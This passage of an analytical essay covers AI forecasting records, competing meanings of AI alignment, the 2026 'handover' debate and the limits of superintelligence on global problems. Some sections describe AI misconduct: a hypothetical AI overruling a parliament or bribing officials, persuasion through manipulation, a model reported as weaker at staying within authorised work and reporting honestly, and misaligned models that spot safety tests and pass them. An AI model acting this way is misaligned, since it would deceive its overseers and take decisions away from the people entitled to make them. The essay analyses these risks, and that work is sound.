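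Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027. The median forecast for this among AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was about 2054, so his miss was small by comparison.

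Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. The errors were mostly about AI's capabilities and sales, but most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Company leaders look less accurate in a much smaller exercise. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had scored five prominent public predictions by September, and only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true on time. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be unnecessary. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish a general success rate. One of the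 misses even fits Todd's account. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and at Anthropic the share passed 80% in May 2026.

*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions for a more systematic check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measure's rate of progress with the scenario's and found that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later revised this to about 75%, and in August they estimated 70–90%.

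The average combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the central run of the original model or the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

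The least accurate prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, on which the whole scenario depends. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A respondent noted that AI companies' revenue, which is closer to real-world usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction.

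By November the same group judged that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's effect on research grew extremely quickly during 2026, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong. Both are probably partly true, since the group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025.

Cotra has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. She reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her 2025 forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark but too low for annual AI revenue, which reached $30.5 billion rather than the $17 billion she predicted. For 2026 she expected a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best models have reached 174.

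She also listed five tasks she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones she gave about 20%. In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple story game. She couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. AI had arguably managed only one of the harder tasks, producing publishable mathematics. Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected.

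Adding a standard correction for excessive caution would therefore be a mistake. It would have made most forecasters' predictions over this period more accurate, but Cotra's benchmark predictions for 2025 worse, and those in *AI 2027* worse still.

### What a short-term record says about unprecedented events

These records show how well forecasters predict revenue and test scores a year or two ahead. Nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions, because none has happened. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

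A forecast can also be wrong when the trend behind it holds. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computers would match the brain's processing power by 2010, and predicted human-level AI by then. As Scene Wiki's *Katja Grace* recounts, computers reached his projected level in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI did not follow. His mistake was to infer intelligence from computing power. The equivalent inferences today are from a one-year time horizon to an automated coder, and from an automated coder to superintelligence.

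Accurate short-term forecasts should still count as evidence, but how much depends on whether the rival views predicted different things. Suppose someone gave an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028 a 30% chance, and the progress of 2026 was 1.5 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 39%. If the same progress was five times as likely, it rises to 68%. Something like the smaller ratio is appropriate for high mathematics scores, because people who expect a chip shortage to slow progress could also have predicted them. A larger ratio is appropriate for a measured acceleration in research, because it is closer to what the two sides disagree about.

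Cotra makes a similar judgement about her own forecasts. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026 and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top experts in every field. AI then reached her easier milestones early, but she did not think she should mechanically raise those chances. She had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

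The next two years will not fully settle the matter either. Erdil gives a 20% chance that an AI will surpass all human experts before 2029. Assume Kokotajlo gives 60%. If it doesn't happen, Erdil will have given the outcome twice the probability that Kokotajlo did, 80% against 40%, which is mild evidence that Erdil's understanding is better. If it does happen, Kokotajlo will have given the outcome three times the probability that Erdil did.

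### Selection and herding

People who already think AGI is near are more likely to make a career of forecasting it. In 2021 Lifland allowed for this by discounting forecasts of early AGI from people who work on AI and AI safety. His own median was 2060, which he moved to about 2050 in July 2022, after underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and to 2031 by April 2025. He probably discounted the early forecasts too much, but his concern was reasonable.

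A reader who picks forecasters by their results in 2026 will mostly pick people who expect the acceleration to continue. After two years of fast progress, everyone who predicted it looks skilful, including people who would have predicted it in any circumstances. Kokotajlo has been right about a great deal, but his median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, then moved to the end of 2030 before moving earlier again.

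Some of the evidence also comes from companies with a stake in the answer. invertedpassion (2026) notes in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that Anthropic is about to go public and benefits from appearing to accelerate. METR reached its own judgement but relied on Anthropic's data.

Forecasters influence one another too. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says his views depend heavily on whom he last talked to. After talking with some colleagues he puts superintelligence decades away, but not after talking with Kokotajlo. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture of the leading AI companies and of San Francisco amplifies any worry about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected.

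The forecasts of November 2026 are closely connected. The AI Futures Project revised its dates on 10 November and named METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. Patel published his essay three days later, citing the same assessment and thanking Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the research and writing. Christiano's interview with Patel followed on 16 November. The next day, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the interview had added to a shift already under way in his views.

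Agreement among forecasters who have read the same assessment and one another's arguments is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked separately. If METR overestimated the acceleration, most of the November forecasts are too early for the same reason. Forecasters should still change their minds when important evidence appears, and a good measurement should move them all in the same direction. Mowshowitz complains that many of them waited for METR to confirm what the companies had been reporting for months.

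## What would "aligned" have to mean for the promise to hold?

If the November forecasts are even roughly right, people may have only a few years to settle what a superintelligence should do, and for whom. The promise about climate change, pandemics and inequality assumes that it will be aligned. People use that word in at least three senses:

- An obedient system does what its operator intends. The operator is whoever controls it, such as a company or a government.
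- A benevolent system does what is good by some moral standard.
- A representative system serves people collectively, by following decisions they reach through a fair process.

The difference hardly matters for a goal nobody objects to, such as a cheap malaria vaccine, but it matters a great deal for climate policy because governments and voters often refuse to cut emissions.

### When a parliament refuses

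Suppose a country's climate agency asks a superintelligence to halve national emissions within ten years. The system produces a workable plan that includes a carbon tax and new power lines. Parliament rejects the plan, and most voters support that decision.

An obedient system defers to its operator, so what it does next depends on who that is. If the government operates it, the system drops the plan and the political obstacle remains. But a foreign state or wealthy company that wants the cuts anyway may not defer to the public, and could have the system bypass parliament, for example by bribing officials or disabling coal plants.

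A benevolent system might calculate that parliament's refusal to act on coal will kill many people, and cut emissions by force. Emissions would fall, but people would lose control of the decision, and probably of later ones too, because the system could overrule parliament on any other issue in the same way. Voters could not remove the system if its judgement was wrong.

It would also need a moral standard, and reasonable standards lead to very different answers. People disagree, for example, about how much weight to give harm in the distant future. Preventing $1 trillion of damage a century from now is worth about $370 billion today at a discount rate of 1% a year, but about $20 billion at 4%. The right rate depends partly on economic growth, which a superintelligence could forecast better than people can, but also on what people owe their descendants. A benevolent system might even think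 it wrong to overrule people at all, in which case the cuts would not happen.

A representative system would accept the vote if the process was fair. But emissions also harm foreigners and people not yet born, who had no vote. In a country of 50 million people, a 60% majority is 30 million people, about 0.4% of humanity. Counting everyone's interests might reverse the result, but it would also let outsiders decide a country's taxes.

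Even when everyone accepts who should vote, the majority may have no consistent preference. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank the options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carbon tax | Subsidies | Do nothing |
| B | Subsidies | Do nothing | Carbon tax |
| C | Do nothing | Carbon tax | Subsidies |

Two-thirds of voters might prefer a tax to subsidies, while two-thirds prefer subsidies to doing nothing and two-thirds prefer doing nothing to the tax. Whatever a superintelligence chose, most voters would prefer another option. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described this problem, and more intelligence does not remove it, because people still have to choose a rule for deciding among the options. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the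 limits of AI systems, but the company admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

### Persuasion, bargaining and cheaper choices

A superintelligence could also try to change what people are willing to choose, rather than defer to their choices or override them. The least troubling way is to make an option cheaper. A government has to force or pay factories to switch to clean steel if it costs 30% more than ordinary steel. But if better engineering makes clean steel 5% cheaper than ordinary steel, factories have a reason to switch on their own, and the government may not need to act.

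The system could also broker agreements. Suppose closing a region's coal mines would save the rest of the country $10 billion and cost the region $4 billion. Any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off, but the deal can fail if the region doubts the money will keep coming. An AI might find terms that solve this, such as a fund that the government pays into in advance and cannot withdraw from, though the two sides would still decide whether to sign.

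Persuasion is harder to judge. If 52% of voters oppose the plan, slightly more than one opponent in 26 must change sides for it to pass. An AI that talks with most voters every week might persuade that many with sound arguments about costs and health, or by learning who is lonely or frightened and what each person finds hard to resist. A system can manipulate people without lying, because it can mislead them by choosing which true facts each of them hears.

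One test of whether the system's persuasion is fair is whether it would still work if people knew how the system was doing it. Another is whether the same technique would work equally well for a bad plan, as flattery would but an honest comparison of costs would not. Both tests are hard to apply to a system that argues far better than anyone checking it. Requiring the system to publish everything it told voters would help, as would giving opponents an equally capable AI. But a fair campaign can lose, so it cannot guarantee lower emissions.

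### Why obedience does not by itself serve the public

Even dictators depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak plans and workers can strike. A ruler or company with millions of obedient AI systems would need far fewer of these people, so an important check on power would weaken. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for AI that follows human intent and stays under human control, and separately for power not to end up with a few companies, governments or individuals. A developer could fully achieve the first goal and still leave power with very few people.

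In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises a well-meant plan that the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, responsible companies would build dangerous AI as early as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin argues that this is functionally the same as openly nationalist plans to win the AI race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side race ahead of everyone else. The two groups might use their lead very differently, but outsiders would have to trust their intentions either way.

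Giving many people obedient systems would limit any one operator's power, but it would also bring the political conflict back. If oil companies, environmental groups and governments each had an obedient superintelligence, they would still disagree about emissions, and all of them would lobby more skilfully.

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In outline, the danger is as follows:

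1. Companies replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, and competition forces their rivals to follow.
2. Governments come to depend on taxing AI companies instead of wages, so they have less to lose by ignoring citizens.
3. Whoever receives the new wealth uses it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

No AI in this account has to be hostile, and each may do exactly what its operator intends. Some oil-rich states suggest how it could happen, since a government funded by oil has less need of its taxpayers' consent. Pensioners, who do little paid work but have a lot of political influence because they vote, are a weak counterexample. They live in countries that depend on other people's work, so their influence is little evidence of what would happen in a country that didn't depend on human work.

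*Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) describes a growing gap between formal authority and effective control, even though each decision to delegate can be rational. For example, a minister might still sign every energy plan but no longer be able to tell a good one from a bad one. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest worry is that in five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

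### The dispute of November 2026

In November, AI leaders argued in public about "handover", the idea that humanity should let a superintelligence direct its future. Supporters think that once AI can prevent disasters and cure diseases better than people, more people will die if humans stay in charge. Alexander has written that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, doubts that anyone could establish this. She also asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and when most of humanity would have consented to it.

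Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also listed remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

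Leaders of rival companies rejected a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he has mixed views about. He added that there may need to be limits on how autonomously AI builds its successors. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human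 control. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

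Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that people in the AI industry do not agree that handing control to AI is good, but they "share the intuition that it is inevitable". He calls this a "silent consensus" (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)).

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be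 beyond our control". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A strict limit that held AI close to human ability would also rule out benefits that only a superintelligence could provide.

Altman's and Amodei's stated positions on governing society are nearly the same. The harder cases fall between governing and completing a task. Designing a reactor is a task and setting a carbon tax is governing, but running a national power grid is partly both, since someone has to decide who loses power in a shortage. Delegating many such jobs to a superintelligence could amount to letting it govern, even though nobody voted for that.

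Mowshowitz thinks the companies reject handover but have no stable plan for avoiding it. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak's plan requires a cap on the pace of progress, but he does not know a good way to impose one, and he thinks people will lose control on the current path.

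### How far alignment has come

Whichever sense of "aligned" people choose, developers would have to build it into the system, and they cannot yet do this reliably with much weaker AI. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised work and at reporting what it had done. It is reassuring that the tests caught this, but the result shows that alignment does not automatically improve with capability.

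Anthropic's assessment of its own models has become slightly less favourable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low. In August 2026, the company rated it as low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with the newer rating, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light, since it relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

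### Why this evidence may not carry over to superintelligence

A model with the wrong goal does little harm if it cannot break out of its developer's computers, but the same goal in a far more capable system could be catastrophic. METR's main reason for accepting a low risk rating, limited capability, would therefore not apply to a superintelligence.

Anthropic says the limitations of its own assessment include the possibilities that models' behaviour could change suddenly with scale and that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Suppose 10% of models are dangerously misaligned, and that 95% of aligned models but only 20% of misaligned ones pass a safety test. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 2%. But if misaligned models recognise the test and behave well, so that 95% of them pass too, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

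Developers also train models by rewarding work that people judge to be good. People can check a short program, but they might miss a serious flaw in a superintelligence's plan for the world's energy supply. Training could then reward plans that merely look good.

One hope is that each generation of AI will help to align the next, so that people never have to supervise a system far more capable than they are without help. If ten generations separate today's models from superintelligence, and each has a 98% chance of passing on the intended goals, the chance that all ten succeed is 82%. People could improve those odds by catching and correcting mistakes, but an intelligence explosion lasting a few months would leave little time for this.

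Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) take the most pessimistic view in *The Problem*. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. They think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they expect this to end in human extinction. Current models are partly aligned, which is some evidence that training can instil good conduct, but weak evidence about how a system would behave if nobody could stop it.

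### What the promise can include

Someone who gives alignment an 80% chance may mean only that a superintelligence would obey its operators. If the operators of an obedient superintelligence have a 70% chance of using it for the public's benefit, the chance of both is 56%. If each of the other four steps in the claim about superintelligence has an 80% chance, requiring public benefit as well as obedience lowers the chance that the whole claim holds from 33% to 23%.

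The possible benefits also depend on what "aligned" means. An obedient system can deliver what its operator wants and has the power to carry out, while a representative one can deliver what people collectively accept. Either could design vaccines or cheaper solar panels. But if people refuse emissions cuts, a system could guarantee the cuts only by overruling or manipulating them. Anyone who promises both a guaranteed solution and continued human control therefore assumes that people will agree to the solution.

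## Which parts of a global problem does more intelligence solve?

Solving a global problem takes more than agreement. Before a new medicine can end a disease, somebody has to discover it, test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at discovery. Optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about how much it would help with the other steps.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

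Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, and gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots. The table lists his five limits on what intelligence can do.

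| Limit | Example | Could more intelligence get round it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Partly, with quicker experiments or fewer of them |
| Missing data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more accelerator results | Yes, once someone builds the instrument |
| Complexity | The paths of three bodies under one another's gravity | Hardly, if the system is chaotic |
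| Human institutions | Rules on clinical trials, opposition to nuclear power | Only as far as people allow |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

Amodei treats physical laws as absolute limits and expects intelligence to find ways around much of what else constrains it over time. Chaos seems almost as hard to get around as a physical law, though. If forecast errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about 20.

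Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering cells. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent is scarce. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten.

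The argument that good ideas in biology often go unused for years is plausible, but CRISPR is a weaker example of it than it looks, because part of the delay was due to missing data. In 2005, biologists worked out what CRISPR was for by matching its sequences to the genomes of viruses, few of which were available in the 1980s.

Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in five to ten years, which is at least as fast on average. These views are compatible because, if each round of experiments takes six months, any number of projects can run in parallel, but each can complete only two rounds in one year, compared with 20 in ten years.

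MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the claim to technology as a whole. They use a growth equation like the one for AI software, in which researchers partly duplicate each other's work and ideas get harder to find. Because of the duplication, making progress ten times as fast first requires about 21.5 times the research effort (21.5^0.75 ≈ 10). Effort must then grow by 40% a year to offset the increasing difficulty, reaching about 620 times its original level after ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches that of human researchers, or roughly ten-million-fold in a decade.

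Research also needs laboratories, equipment and physical labour, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate make up about 30% of the total input. If these physical inputs don't grow, their equation implies that a century of progress in a decade would require thinking to increase roughly 7,000-fold instead of 620-fold. That is still far below ten million, so they consider that much progress more likely than not.

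This result depends on the assumption that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favorable case, in which researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel. Ten million times as much effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear". Progress would reach that speed only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, progress would average about seven times its normal speed, so ten years would bring about 70 years of progress, or less if ideas also get harder to find.

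An average can also hide slow progress in the fields that matter most here. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a decade could contain a century of progress with none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced enough. AI has already transformed mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but a century of progress there would not by itself cure diseases.

### What one slow step does to the total

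A simple formula shows how much the remaining steps matter. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of a process by a factor of s and leaves everything else alone. The whole process then speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1−p). Computer engineers call the rule Amdahl's law.

| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI is infinitely fast |
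|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can speed up 80% of a process, AI that is ten times as fast as people makes the whole process about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI makes it only five times as fast. So a superintelligence that only did the same steps faster would add relatively little to what a more modest AI could do. By the same formula, AI would have to shorten at least 90% of the work in biology, including much of the waiting for experiments, for the whole field to move ten times as fast, as Amodei predicts.

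The optimists' best reply is that a superintelligence could redesign the process. Suppose a medicine takes ten years to develop, eight for research and two for testing. Instant research cuts the total to two years, a fivefold speed-up. If the AI also finds a way to test the medicine in one year, the speed-up is tenfold. Once research takes no time, any further gain has to come from faster testing, which the formula treats as fixed.

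Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and standard sample-size calculations support this. A trial usually needs about 13,500 patients in each group to detect a drug that cuts deaths from 10% to 9%, but only about 135 to detect one that cuts them to 2%. Better drugs would need much smaller trials, but if the deaths happen over five years, doctors may still have to wait most of that time to count them.

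A quicker measure, such as a blood test that predicts who will die, could remove the wait. Researchers would first have to follow some patients for the full five years to show that the test predicts deaths, so it would save little time for the first drug but much more for later ones. If existing records already contain both the blood samples and the deaths, an AI might be able to validate the test without that first wait.

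Redesign can also be slow when it involves buildings and staff. *AI as Normal Technology* uses the electrification of factories as an analogy. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about 40 years. A superintelligence could have designed the new layout quickly, but owners would still have been reluctant to scrap a working factory.

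Robots might speed up construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that could each build a copy of itself in two years, with three-quarters of them doing so at any time. The number of factories would then grow 1.75-fold every two years, or about 16-fold in ten years. They think growth could eventually be much faster, since a Tesla factory in Shanghai took ten months to build. Their scenario requires robots far more capable than today's, and people would have to build the first ones, so growth would be slowest in the early years.

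### Does adoption set the pace?

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, developed his view with Sayash Kapoor in a long essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing a technology, turning it into a product and getting people to use it as separate steps. A review in Jotwell, a law journal, illustrates the steps with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it and the law firms that adopt the tool. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that delays arise partly because companies must build products, organisations must change how they work, and both must satisfy regulators.

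Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument partly on about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They say their argument applies even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up".

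*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, although the most eager ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Those doctors didn't wait for a hospital to buy software, because a general AI fits into existing work much as an assistant does.

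This reply is strong for AI companies, which can use a new model for research the day it is ready, but much weaker for global problems. A single eager company can win a race, whereas a disease persists wherever the cure has not arrived, however quickly other places adopt it. A doctor consulting a chatbot is also a much smaller change than a health system reorganising itself around AI.

How far the argument applies to a superintelligence depends on what causes the delay. If hospitals hold back because AI makes mistakes, a more reliable system will spread faster. Self-driving cars are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor note that they took over two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand driving on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a future AI might need much less data.

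Even an AI that learns a task quickly may need a long time to prove that it has. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet of AI cars must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone can be 95% confident, from crash records alone, that it is safer. More intelligence does not reduce that mileage, but it could supply other evidence, such as simulations, though regulators would have to trust them. And if people don't want a technology, the delay in adopting it can last however intelligent its inventor was.

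### Is there one scale of intelligence?

Tanya de Villiers-Botha, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University, doubts that "more intelligent" has a clear enough meaning to support the promise that superintelligence could solve global problems. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a chapter in the book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions. Bats and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their lives, and it isn't obvious that either would benefit from more intelligence. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to end poverty should therefore say which abilities it would need.

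She also argues that a system with every possible ability might take so long to calculate an answer to a problem like climate change that the answer came too late, while a more limited system could be fast enough but lack an ability the problem requires.

The AI Futures Project, replying to a similar argument from Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that people can compare extremes without a single scale. It is hard to say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. Likewise, a jumbo jet is larger than a person by length, weight or volume.

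That answers the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but not de Villiers-Botha's question about which abilities a problem needs. Her dilemma is less convincing, because a system can be useful without having every ability, and the fact that it could lack a crucial one isn't evidence that it will.

More intelligence may help little with some tasks because people are already close to the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be exactly at the human level, since new methods have repeatedly beaten the best earlier forecasters.

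The AI Futures Project grants that forecasting is more likely to be near its limit than, for example, energy generation. But a low limit on forecasting would not restrict every other ability. Battery design probably has no similarly low limit, since the best possible design may be far better than anything people have made.

De Villiers-Botha's strongest complaint is that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman ability would solve the largest problems. Amodei does explain this for biology, naming particular tools and giving reasons to expect more of them. He is less confident about inequality and economic growth, where corruption, weak institutions and distrust obstruct progress, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours peace or democracy. Her complaint therefore applies much more to social problems than to scientific ones.

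### Known solutions that people do not use

Many problems persist even though someone already knows what would work. De Villiers-Botha argues that the hardest ones require very many people to stop acting in their own short-term interest. She says a solution would have to be effective, affordable, quick and morally acceptable to everyone, and that there may be none. Requiring that everyone find it morally acceptable is too strict, since hardly any public policy meets that standard. But the need for cooperation is real, though an invention can sometimes remove it.

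Suppose 20 towns share a polluted lake. A treatment plant costs the town that builds it $10 million and gives every town $1 million in benefits. Each plant is worth $20 million to the towns together, but a town that builds one alone loses $9 million, so no town builds one without an agreement.

If a superintelligence designs a plant that costs half as much, a town that builds alone still loses $4 million, so the design helps only if the lower price makes an agreement easier to reach. If the plant costs less than $1 million, every town gains by building its own, and no agreement is necessary. To remove the need for an agreement, the invention has to bring the cost below what each town gains from its own plant, which is much harder than bringing it below what all the towns gain together.

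Whether the objection would hold for any intelligence depends largely on why people refuse. If they refuse a solution because it costs too much, a capable enough AI could often find one they would accept, provided that a cheap enough solution is physically possible. But if two sides want the same thing and only one can have it, such as control of a territory, no invention can give it to both, and either side can reject any compromise the AI proposes.

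Amodei argues that people usually adopt new medicines and phones eventually because each person can decide alone, while technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. A superintelligence would therefore probably find it easier to spread a better painkiller than a new kind of reactor, even if both designs were excellent.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions and leave "only pure, undiluted progress". Those institutions do cause delay, but some of the delay is useful because it gives courts time to hear objections and safety agencies time to catch harmful drugs.

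Faster invention could also make agreement harder to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If technology alone sped up tenfold, it would be as if people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help leaders understand their choices sooner, but parliaments and voters would still have far more to decide in the same time.

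### A five-part test

Climate change, pandemics and inequality differ in which of these obstacles matter most, so it helps to put the same five questions to each.

| Part of the solution | Question | What more intelligence could change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does anyone know what would work? | The most, especially where good data exist or tests are quick |
| Physical building | What has to be built, and how much of it? | Better designs and, with capable robots, faster construction |
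| Time for testing | How long before anyone can tell that it works and is safe? | Fewer rounds and smaller trials, though some waiting remains |
| Agreement | Who has to consent, and who would lose? | Lower costs and better bargains, which people can still refuse |
| Distribution | Who would receive the benefits, and who would pay? | Cheaper goods and better logistics, but not necessarily a willingness to share |

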